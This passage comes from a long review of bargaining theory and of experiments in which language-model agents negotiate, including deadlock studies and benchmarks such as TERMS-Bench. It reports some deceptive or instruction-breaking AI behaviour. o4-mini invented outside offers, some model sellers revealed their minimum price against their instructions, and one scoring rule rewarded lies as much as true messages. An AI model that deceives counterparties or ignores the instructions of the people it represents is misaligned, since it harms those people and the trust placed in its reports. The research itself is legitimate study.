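Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. Three of the four gained overall, but the 14B seller lost so many deals that its average share of the available surplus fell from 38% to 29%. The second stage reversed nearly all of these changes. Bergemann and colleagues blame the score, which gave no surplus points for walking away, so almost any profitable deal was better than none. A loss-making deal also earned no surplus points, so the models had little reason to refuse one. In talks with no surplus against OpenAI's o3-mini, the 8B seller made loss-making deals 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after both stages.

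The score did not depend on whether messages were true. A message could help only by changing what GPT-4.1 offered or accepted, so a lie raised the score as much as a true message with the same effect. The consistency check covered only offers. A model lost points if it accepted worse terms than it had already refused, but not if it wrote that it could go no lower and then went lower.

Bergemann and colleagues didn't test whether the models learned to lie or whether their messages affected prices. An experimenter could easily use their set-up to test the effect on prices by removing the message command, repeating the same negotiations and comparing the results.

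### Revealing a limit only after the other side commits

The buyer with a ceiling of 60 had no reason to prove it, because the seller would have charged him 60. But suppose the seller first commits to a price of 50 for anyone who proves a ceiling of 60, and 90 for everyone else. This buyer now gains 10, and the seller earns 36.7 on average instead of 33.3. Buyers with higher ceilings are no worse off. A verbal claim would not be enough, since every buyer would say his ceiling was 60 to get the lower price.

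In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study software agents that can disclose private information conditionally. For example, a buyer's agent could inspect the seller's program and reveal the buyer's budget only if the program was bound to offer a lower price. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditional disclosure makes fully efficient outcomes possible without a mediator, including in some cases where unconditional disclosure would not.

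*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing irrevocably to a conditional choice. In the games that Nigel Howard studied in 1971, only one player at a time could make a choice that depended on the other's. If both players make such choices, each may end up waiting for the other.

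The buyer has to trust that the program he inspects is the one that will run, and that the seller can't replace it once she knows his budget. The seller has to trust whoever signed the budget. A genuine budget shows only what the buyer can pay. If his limit depends on how much he wants the item, no document can prove it. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that neither side can check the other's value, so conditional disclosure can get around the theorem only where values are provable.

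### Agents that forget what they saw

Selling an idea is harder, because the buyer can't judge its worth until the seller describes it, and after hearing it may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem in 1962. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution that relies on AI agents being able to forget.

An inventor and an investor each send an agent into a trusted execution environment, secure hardware designed to run a program without letting anyone outside see its data. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor's agent describes the idea in full, and the agents bargain. If both accept, the system releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes the session.

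Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help, and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, she keeps it to herself and gets 40. With protection, the agents in Stephenson and colleagues' model split the extra 60 evenly, so the investor pays her 70 and gains 30.

Both sides have to trust the hardware, and Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might extract secrets from it. They suggest splitting each secret among five providers, so that at least three would have to collude to steal it. They estimate that this could protect about $1 billion, because above that amount the theft would be worth the risk of getting caught.

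The estimate rests on rough guesses about how likely providers are to get caught and how much business they would then lose. It also assumes that detection becomes much more likely as more providers collude. If each provider's breach were instead detected independently, the same formula would give about $340 million. The limit applies to everything a single breach could expose, so many small secrets could together exceed it.

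Both sides must also trust their agents' judgement. The budget prevents extreme overpayment, and the inventor's agent can reject a low offer. But in the model, an investor's agent that is equally likely to estimate too high or too low loses half of the deals. An agent inside the hardware may be able to test software, but it can't confirm that a drug works in patients, that the inventor owns the idea, or that she hasn't already sold it.

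### Agents that can't tell whether they are safe

The proposal works only if the inventor's agent is willing to discuss the invention. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten language models by giving each an invention to sell and having it answer a buyer's enquiry. Some sellers could request an attestation, a certificate from the hardware confirming which program is running. The experimenters simulated both the hardware and the certificate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

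| Evidence given to the seller's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No claim of secure hardware | 0.303 |
| A claim of secure hardware | 0.445 |
| The claim and a passing attestation | 0.468 |
| The claim and a failing attestation | 0.091 |

The claim of security alone raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023. On average, a buyer who lied about the security would have learned almost as much as one who could prove it. Even with a passing attestation, the agents held back more than half of what they could have disclosed, although under the theory they should have disclosed all of it.

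The effect of a passing attestation varied widely between models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640 but cut GPT-4o's by 71%. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. Each run measured only one reply, so some agents may have been saving details for later. One of the tested models also served as the judge.

Bottazzi and Park had earlier compared ordinary and protected talks in the board game Diplomacy. The language-model players formed fewer and weaker alliances when talks were protected, although the researchers had expected protection to encourage alliances.

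A language model's only information about its hardware comes from the text it receives, so it has little basis for judging whether that hardware is secure. A safer design would have conventional software check the attestation and give the agent the secret only if the check passes. The agent would then need clear instructions to disclose the secret.

### Proving a fact without showing it

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer whose bank has signed a record of his balance could prove that the balance exceeds $100,000 without showing the exact figure. The seller would have to trust the bank and the proof software, and she would still not know how much the buyer was willing to pay.

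Such proofs are less useful for an unfamiliar product, because the buyer has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds using little fuel, but the item is an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that a rival had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped other countries avoid dead ends.

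Another technique, secure multi-party computation, lets parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing those inputs to each other. A buyer and a seller could each enter a price limit and learn only whether they have a deal and at what price. They would have to trust the software. If other parties helped with the calculation, the buyer and seller would also have to trust them not to combine their pieces of the secret inputs.

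The calculation can't detect false limits. If it set the price at the midpoint of the two figures, the traders would be playing the sealed-bid game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, and would have the same reasons to misstate their limits.

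## Deadlock when no price is hidden

Two bargainers who know everything about each other can still fail to agree. If the buyer and seller in the running example know each other's limits, they still have to settle on one price between 40 and 120, and each prefers a different one. They would learn nothing new from proofs or secure hardware.

### Three ways of not converging

Talks fail to converge if the parties don't agree on one proposal within the rounds allowed. In the table, each cell gives the seller's price, then the buyer's.

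| Pattern | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions | 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 |
| Oscillation | 100 / 60 | 85 / 75 | 100 / 60 | 85 / 75 |
| No ratification | 100 / 60 | 90 / 70 | 82 / 78 | 80 / 80, but neither accepts |

With fixed positions, neither side moves. In oscillation, both sides move, but later offers undo earlier ones, as happened with the trade-in allowance in one of Cosentino and colleagues' car sales. When ratification is missing, the parties find terms that suit them both but never formally accept them.

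Three or more parties can keep switching between proposals even if every move is sensible. Suppose three partners divide 12 by majority vote, starting from a proposal of 6, 6 and 0. The third partner can offer the first 7 and keep 5. The second partner, who would now get nothing, can offer the third 6 and keep 6. The first can then offer the second 7 and keep 5, and so on. Each new proposal gives two of the three partners more than the one before, so the bargaining can continue indefinitely unless a rule makes the first accepted proposal final.

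### Rival standards of fairness

Suppose Ada and Ben are planning a joint project, and both know every payoff. If they don't agree, each gets 0. They can choose 0 for Ada and 10 for Ben, 6 for her and 8 for him, or 10 for her and 0 for him. They can also choose any point on the straight lines between neighbouring deals. On this frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses.

The product of their gains is 48 at (6, 8), 42 at (7, 6) and about 41.7 at (5, 8.33), so the Nash solution is (6, 8).

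In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Ada and Ben could each get at most 10, so their gains must be equal. Between (6, 8) and (10, 0), Ben gets 20 − 2x when Ada gets x. Setting x = 20 − 2x gives each of them about 6.67.

| Rule | What it does | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 6 | 8 |
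| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of the gains | 6 | 8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalises each side's fraction of its best possible gain | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller gain | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Ada can't get her 6.67 if Ben gets his 8, because a deal that gives her 6.67 leaves him at most 6.67. If both insist, they get nothing, although Ada would give up only 0.67 by accepting Ben's deal, and Ben only 1.33 by accepting hers. In a last round, Ada does better by insisting than by accepting 6 only if the chance that Ben gives way is above 90%. For Ben, who can accept 6.67 or insist on 8, the chance that Ada gives way must be above 83%.

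Ada and Ben can each defend their preferred rule with a principle. Ada can argue that better opportunities should never make anyone worse off. Suppose a new option gives her 10 and Ben 6.67, and all the old deals remain available. Under the Nash solution, they choose the new option and Ben's gain falls from 8 to 6.67, while under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both gains rise to 7.5.

Ben can reply that removing deals nobody chose should not change the outcome. If they rule out every deal that gives Ada more than 6.67, the Nash solution stays at (6, 8). But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives Ada 5.45 and Ben 8.18, even though their earlier choice is still available. No rule satisfies both principles along with Nash's other conditions, so further argument may not bring Ada and Ben closer to agreement.

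### Agents trained on different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study what happens when companies build such standards into their agents. They call it normative disagreement when independently trained agents follow inconsistent principles for choosing among deals that would benefit both.

Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1, which is the larger total. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, which gives the worse-off player more. Tossing a coin between the two concerts gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss. Disagreement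 over fairness therefore arises only when the players' situations differ.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on four small games. Two of the games had one obvious way to cooperate, and the other two had several that favoured different players. The agents were not language models, and they knew each other's rewards in full. Agents that had trained separately usually still cooperated when paired in the games with one obvious solution. In the other games, cooperation fell slightly if both agents pursued the same fairness standard and sharply if they pursued different ones. In one game, an agent programmed to punish cheating also punished opponents that were only following a different fairness standard.

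Tests that pair a language model with a copy of itself can entirely miss a clash between standards of fairness, because the two copies probably share the same standard. Liang and Xu's main experiment and the grocery negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues both paired models this way.

Stastny and colleagues tried giving an agent a list of acceptable standards and letting it switch at random when its opponent seemed to follow a different one. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' lists had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts two standards ends up with the one its opponent prefers if the opponent accepts no other. Each company therefore has a reason to deploy an agent that accepts only the company's preferred standard, and two such agents deadlock again if their standards differ.

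### Issues that nobody can divide or trade

Money makes bargaining easier because the parties can move a price by any amount. Suppose instead that two towns have funding for one hospital, which is worth 10 to the town that gets it and nothing to the other. The possible outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 10), with no compromise between them. The towns could toss a coin, which gives each an expected value of 5, or the town that gets the hospital could pay the other compensation. Both solutions need a commitment, since the town that loses a toss, for example, will want to reopen the question.

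Compensation doesn't work if a party regards an issue as sacred, meaning that the party won't trade it for any amount of money. If two groups both feel this way about owning the same shrine, there may be no deal that both would accept. If there is none, an impasse is not a failure in the sense used here, because there was no surplus to lose. The case is harder when a group would accept a different kind of concession, such as shared access, but the talks cover only money. A party may also call an issue sacred simply to make its demand look immovable.

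### Commitments that nobody can withdraw

Thomas Schelling explained why immovable demands are attractive in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet improves his bargaining position because any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can see that he won't go higher.

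The tactic can cause an impasse if both sides use it. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford analysed bargainers who try to commit without knowing how much they would lose by backing down later. A simplified version uses the surplus of 80 from the running example. Buyer and seller can each stay flexible or try to commit to a gain of 60, and an attempt succeeds 40% of the time. If neither is committed, they get 40 each. If only one is committed, that bargainer gets 60 and the other gets 20. If both are committed, they get nothing.

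Trying to commit raises the buyer's expected gain from 40 to 48 if the seller stays flexible, and from 32 to 33.6 if the seller also tries. The buyer should therefore try in either case, and so should the seller. When both try, each expects 33.6, less than the 40 each would have had if neither had tried. Both attempts succeed 16% of the time, and the talks then collapse, even though neither the cost nor the ceiling is hidden and both bargainers act sensibly.

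If attempts to commit succeeded more than half the time, a bargainer who expected the other side to try would do better to stay flexible. Reliable commitments can therefore lead to fewer failed negotiations than unreliable ones, provided both sides know who will commit.

### When everyone has to agree

Adding parties makes each of these problems worse. If each party independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.8, two parties will both accept it 64% of the time, but six will all accept it only 26% of the time. Allowing the deal to pass with one dissenter raises the six-party figure to 66%. Requiring unanimity also gives every party a veto, so the last one to agree can ask for most of the gain.

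In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) found that five language-model agents negotiating a regulation almost always deadlocked. Andric was studying whether such models can stand in for people in simulated negotiations. In two scenarios, a financial authority and four interest groups negotiated limits on banks' trading. In the third, an electricity authority and four groups negotiated over who should lose power first in a shortage.

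The talks lasted at most fifteen turns, about three per agent. On each turn, one agent saw its ranked objectives, its red lines and the previous five turns. It then chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gave a short public reason. Every prompt stated that the authority would decide unresolved issues after the final turn, "based on positions taken".

A program classified the outcome from the agents' last ten actions, because the agents never signed a text. It counted a compromise if at least three of the ten were concessions, made by at least two agents. It counted a consensus if at least eight were support or concessions, including every action in the final round.

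Andric compared agents with no aid, agents using their provider's reasoning mode, and agents that kept a private notebook. Before each action, an agent with a notebook updated five entries: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. He ran each combination of model and aid 45 times, 15 in each scenario.

| Model | Agreements with no aid | Agreements with reasoning mode | Agreements with notebook |
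|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | not available | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Agents reached agreement in 1 of 315 runs without the notebook and in 141 of 180 with it. Reasoning made no difference in these runs, though DeepSeek reached agreement in 2 of 45 when Andric repeated its reasoning runs with more room to write.

The reasoning models failed in different ways. GPT-5.2 countered on every turn of all 45 runs, a clear case of fixed positions. DeepSeek's agents moved much more. In the electricity scenario, at least one agent softened its position in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of actions. Andric read the closing turns of these runs to check whether the program had missed any deals that the agents had reached in substance. Although the agents had made progress on other terms, some party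 in every run was still rejecting another's core demand, most often a clause that let the utilities recover their costs.

### What the notebook changed

Andric ran further tests, mostly with Gemini, to find out which feature of the notebook mattered.

| Change | Agreements |
|---|---|
| More room to write, but no notebook | 0 of 90 |
| Notebooks with other kinds of entries | 0 of 60 |
| Free-form private notes | 0 of 15 |
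| A ready-made summary of concessions and time left | 0 of 15 |
| The original notebook with its concession vocabulary removed | 10 of 10 |

The agents reached agreement only when they wrote their own record of the bargaining. Extra space or memory in general was not enough. Andric suggests that such a record may help an agent recognise when a deal is close. Alternatively, the entries may lead the agent to expect concessions. Removing the vocabulary doesn't rule this out, because the notebook still recorded how the bargaining was going.

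### Was it rational to hold out?

The agents may have had good reason not to settle. They lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority, and because that decision would depend on the positions they had taken, making a concession might weaken an agent's case. Human arbitration can weaken the incentive to bargain for the same reason. The authority was also one of the five agents, and it had little to fear from its own decision.

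Andric's answer relies partly on scripted agents that played the first banking scenario under the same rules. Agents that conceded more often as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Agents that waited until the others had moved enough succeeded in 7 of 15. Agents that never conceded, or conceded mainly in response to others, succeeded in none. Agreement was therefore possible, but the results don't show whether it was worth having, because the scripted agents conceded on instruction and the game had no numerical payoffs.

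The notebook results are better evidence. Agents with and without notebooks faced the same authority and deadline. If the models had worked out that holding out was best, keeping a record of the talks should not have changed their behaviour in most runs, so their deadlock probably didn't come from a careful calculation of their interests. But the comparison can't show which behaviour was the mistake, since the agents with notebooks may have conceded too much. Andric notes that their near-universal compromise is also unlike human behaviour. In the studies he cites, American agencies that negotiate rules with interested parties reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases.

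He also argues that agents holding out rationally would have produced repetitive transcripts, whereas DeepSeek's agents explored options and softened their positions. However, an agent that expects the authority to decide based on its position might concede minor points to look reasonable and stand firm on the main one. Giving the agents numerical payoffs and varying how much the authority's decision was worth to them would test this directly.

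GPT-5.2 reliably closed deals in Liang and Xu's supply-contract talks, so it had no general inability to do so. But those talks had two parties, exact profits and a simple way to accept an offer, while Andric's talks had five parties, no numbers and no single proposal that everyone had to vote on. Andric's experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Six parties and a harbour

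When a negotiation game has scores, researchers can check whether an acceptable deal existed. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a game for language models, based on a classroom exercise about building a sports complex in a harbour. Six parties, including the developer, an environmental group and a labour union, negotiate five issues with three to five options each. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept.

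The developer proposes the first deal, the parties make proposals for 24 rounds, and the developer proposes the final deal. That deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and one other party with a veto. By one count, 55 of the 720 possible deals satisfy this rule, but only 12 meet all six parties' minimums.

GPT-4, the best model in the original tests, proposed a passing final deal in 81% of runs and one that suited everybody in 33%. The developer proposed a passing deal at some point in every run, so in the failed runs it had found one and then moved away from it.

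Two teams have since repeated the experiment. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games* (Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2025) ran each condition 20 times with newer models. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a passing deal. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
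| Harbour | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Harbour, reworded | 86 | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

Mistral-Small did much better than GPT-4o mini in the harbour game but failed completely in game 3, so a model's ranking in one game is a poor guide to its ranking in another. GPT-4o mini's success rate in the harbour game ranged from 5% to 65% depending on which reasoning steps it was prompted to take, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the original scoring code that could have inflated its results. One lowered the developer's minimum by 10 points, and another substituted an earlier deal when the developer's last one was invalid.

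When the experimenters told all six agents to be greedy, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 85% to 15%, and GPT-4's had fallen from 81% to 26%. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55% of runs when all the agents cooperated, 50% when all were told to be greedy and, more surprisingly, 90% when one had instructions to sabotage the deal.

The second reproduction may explain why sabotage did so little harm. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had the developer propose a final deal without talking to anyone. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 9 of 10 runs this way, compared with 8 of 10 when all six agents negotiated. The developer could get most of what it needed from the public description of the game. For example, nearby cities were described as fearing a loss of tourists and wanting compensation, so a medium payment was an obvious compromise.

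The other agents also had no real vote. If a deal met a party's minimum, the program accepted it on that party's behalf, so no party could hold out for more. García and colleagues conclude that the game mainly measures whether the developer can find one acceptable deal. Most of the game's failures therefore happened because a single agent failed to find such a deal, and they provide little evidence about deadlock among six agents.

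### The vote that nobody knew was decisive

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent a real vote. Five parties negotiated five issues with four options each, which made 1,024 possible packages. They took turns proposing a package for up to 15 rounds, and the first package to win four of the five votes became the agreement. One party secretly wanted no deal. Whenever it voted no, a package needed the votes of all four other parties, so any one of them could block it.

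Every game had at least seven packages that all four honest parties could accept. In the main version, two of the four had instructions to bargain hard and to accept little more than their minimum only after seeing evidence that they could not do better. Each model played 200 games with no information about earlier ones.

| Model, with reasoning | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 95.5% |
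| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 41.5% |

DeepSeek usually reached agreement despite one blocker and two hard bargainers, and almost none of its deals left a party below its minimum. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in about two thirds of its deals at least one party accepted less than its minimum.

Gemini and Grok failed mostly by not ratifying acceptable deals. Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that met their own minimums, and Grok's rejected 81%. Even when an honest party proposed a package that suited all four parties, the package passed only 9% of the time with Gemini and 11% with Grok.

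Some of this was a gamble. One agent rejected a package worth 77 points to it because it hoped for one worth 92. If its minimum was 65, it was risking a gain of 12 for a possible gain of 27. That made sense only if its chance of getting the better package was above 44%, and because the scores were private, it had to guess that chance. The instructions to bargain hard also encouraged such gambles.

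To test whether experience would help, Sarker and colleagues had the same parties play 20 games in a row and rate each other's trustworthiness after each one. By the fifth game, between 82.5% and 100% of the honest agents' assessments gave the blocker the lowest trust score. But giving agents these scores without advice on how to use them did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either Gemini or Grok.

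The agents had identified the blocker but rarely realised that its rejection made their own votes decisive. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores, and up to 48% of Grok's, a package that suited every honest party failed because one hard bargainer joined the blocker in rejecting it. The hard bargainer recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote was decisive. In one final round, a Gemini agent reasoned that the blocker's likely rejection meant "failure regardless of my vote", but a single rejection could not stop the package, which failed because the agent rejected it too.

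In games with one hard bargainer, explicit advice on using the scores raised Grok's agreement rate from 45.5% to 68.5%. With the same advice but random scores, the rate was 55.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from knowing who the blocker was. Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok's agents the scores they had formed without advice and told them how to use those scores. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had rated each other. Nearly all of the advice's effect came from better use of the same information.

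With advice, Grok's hard bargainers more often reasoned that the blocker would never give way and settled. Gemini's agents identified the blocker at least as well as Grok's did, but they ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74% to 94% of the rejections that defeated an acceptable package. In the main version of the game, the same advice did not significantly change how often they reached a deal.

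## What language-model negotiation benchmarks measure

How well an agent seems to negotiate depends partly on the benchmark, a fixed test that scores many models in the same way. Its designers choose which negotiations to run, who the agent negotiates with and what counts as success.

### Four agents, four winners

Suppose four agents each negotiate 150 sales as the seller. In 100 of the talks, a deal would create a surplus of 80. In the other 50, each side would lose 20 from a deal.

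| Agent | Deals in the 100 talks with a surplus | Seller's share in those deals | Deals in the 50 talks without a surplus | Total gain for both sides | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 35% | 30 | 6,800 | 2,200 |
| B | 95 | 45% | 2 | 7,520 | 3,380 |
| C | 70 | 65% | 5 | 5,400 | 3,540 |
| D | 80 | 50% | 0 | 6,400 | 3,200 |

Agent A has the highest agreement rate, but almost a quarter of its deals lose money. Agent B creates the most value for the two sides together. Agent C takes the largest share of each good deal and earns slightly more than B for its owner, although it fails to close 30 good deals. Agent D is the only one that never agrees to a loss. If agents were penalized for taking longer, the ranking could change again, as it did in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

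Most early negotiation tests of language models reported payoffs from talks between two models. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024. Bianchi and colleagues used their NegotiationArena benchmark to show that behavioural cues could raise an agent's payoff by up to 20%, and Xia and colleagues found that models struggled as buyers. When two models negotiate with each other, a poor result may be due to either one.

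### An opponent with a known hidden type

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in TERMS-Bench by making the opponent a program. In each negotiation, the program has a hidden type, which consists of its price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only prices and messages, while the evaluator knows everything, including the hidden type.

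The program accepts an offer only if it is within the program's limit, and is more likely to accept if the offer is generous, its urgency is high or the deadline is close. After the first few rounds it may end the negotiation, but only if the offer is beyond its limit. Otherwise it makes a counteroffer between its last price and its limit. For example, a program selling with a limit of 40 might ask for 100, then concede a fifth of the remaining distance each time, to 88 and then about 78. It concedes less if the agent has just conceded a lot, and it never takes back a concession.

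Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 talks, a third of which had no surplus. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple rules that concede a fixed fraction of the distance to their own limit with every offer. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the number of talks in which the agent broke a hard rule, for instance by offering a price beyond its own limit.

| Agent | Agreement rate where a surplus existed | Surplus share in deals | Surplus share counting failed talks as zero | Talks with a broken rule |
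|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Rule that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 0.0% |

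Every model except GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in at least 95.1% of the talks where a deal was possible. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives 93.4% as the lowest rate, but no model in their results table has that rate.) Doubao agreed slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but earned much less. In the running example, where the surplus is 80, Doubao would gain about 42 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 about 56.

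The 30% rule can't read a message or form a belief, yet it matched the highest agreement rate. This happened because the opponent usually offers a better price if an agent waits, and the agent can accept that price at any time. Agreement is therefore easy to reach in this test, and surplus share is far more informative.

The models also almost always refused bad deals. In 7,800 talks without a surplus, they made only one deal, by Qwen3.6-Plus. However, GLM-5.1 broke a hard rule in 24 of its talks, and Zhang and colleagues report that it made offers beyond its own limit when no surplus existed. The program didn't accept those offers, so a count of loss-making deals doesn't capture these violations.

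### Messages that made the agents do worse

In TERMS-Bench, a program chooses the opponent's action before GPT-5.2 writes the accompanying message, so the wording can't change the opponent's price. Zhang and colleagues could therefore pair opponents that bargain by the same rules but talk differently. In each pair, one opponent's tone reflects its true stance, pressing if it is aggressive and warm if it is conciliatory, while the other writes only neutral, noncommittal messages.

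All 13 models did worse against the expressive opponent, although an agent that understood the tone should do better and one that ignored it should do equally well against both opponents. Their surplus share fell by 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by up to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. For nine of the models, the drop was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents conceding too much to a warm opponent and reacting badly to pressure.

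The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a message's information from that of its emotional tone. A test with an opponent that followed the same pricing rules but sounded warm or aggressive at random would show whether tone alone causes the harm. Zhang and colleagues included an opponent with unreliable messages, but its prices were also noisier.

The effect also depends on what other information the agent has. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eleven models, using prices and descriptions of real products sold on Amazon. The drop shrank for all eleven, by a median of 4.0 points, probably because a product's usual price gave them a more reliable reference. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

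### Telling the agent the hidden type

Zhang and colleagues repeated the same negotiations but gave the agent more information, to separate bad guesses about the opponent from bad play. In one version, the agent received the correct probabilities for the opponent's type, given what had happened so far. In another, it was told the type. They compared the results with those of a reference strategy calculated to be the best possible against the opponent program.

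For each model, the table shows what share of the gap between its normal result and the reference each step closed. Each row adds up to 100%.

| Model | Correct probabilities | Knowing the actual type | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini barely benefited from knowing everything about its opponent, so its main weakness was in choosing what to do. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from accurate probabilities about its opponent's type, but a great deal from knowing the type for certain. With that knowledge it even beat the reference strategy, because the reference strategy has to infer the type and approximates its beliefs on a coarse grid. The reference strategy is therefore useful for comparison, but it isn't an upper limit on how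 well an agent that knows the type can do.

In the grocery negotiations, Claude Opus 4.7 got less than half of the surplus when it alone knew the other side's limit. This result may conflict with the one from TERMS-Bench because the opponents were different. Each grocery agent faced a copy of itself, which could open with an extreme price and stay close to it. The opponent in TERMS-Bench is a program that moves towards its limit by rule, so an agent that knows the limit can tell how much further the price may fall.

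The models had little success working out the type themselves. Zhang and colleagues asked the agents for their beliefs in every round, and the leading models' beliefs were no more accurate after ten rounds than at the start. The models were worst at judging the opponent's stance. The agents reported these beliefs themselves, though, and may not have based their offers on them.

### Limits the agent has to calculate

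A buyer in the main test is simply told the highest price it may pay. In a commercial version, the buyer is a merchant that has to work this out. If it buys n items that resell for v each, with a handling cost of c per item and a fixed cost of h, its highest profitable price is

v − c − h/n.

For 10 items that resell at $20, with $3 of handling each and $50 of fixed costs, this comes to $12.

GPT-4o-mini broke no hard rules in the main test, but 32.6% of the deals it closed as a merchant lost money. It also walked away from 66% of its negotiations and missed 80% of the profit it could have made. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of its possible profit and earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule. A test that gives an agent its limit can make the agent look safer than it would be in a business where it has to calculate the limit itself.

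### Models and people bargaining over one house

The reference strategy in TERMS-Bench is the best response to a program, and doesn't show how people would do. Shah and colleagues compared models with people, using records from an earlier study in which people bargained over a house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. They gave similar instructions to four small OpenAI models and ran 100 negotiations between copies of each.

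| Negotiators | Median price with free conversation | Seller's share at that price | Median price with numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |

People usually split the surplus evenly, while two of the models typically gave all of it to the buyer, partly because several of the sellers revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. In 30% of cases, people relied mainly on listening and asking about the other side's needs, compared with less than 5% for any model. o4-mini invented an outside offer in 7% of its talks, compared with 3% for people.

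Shah and colleagues also described how each side's offers moved, by fitting the curve

offer in turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

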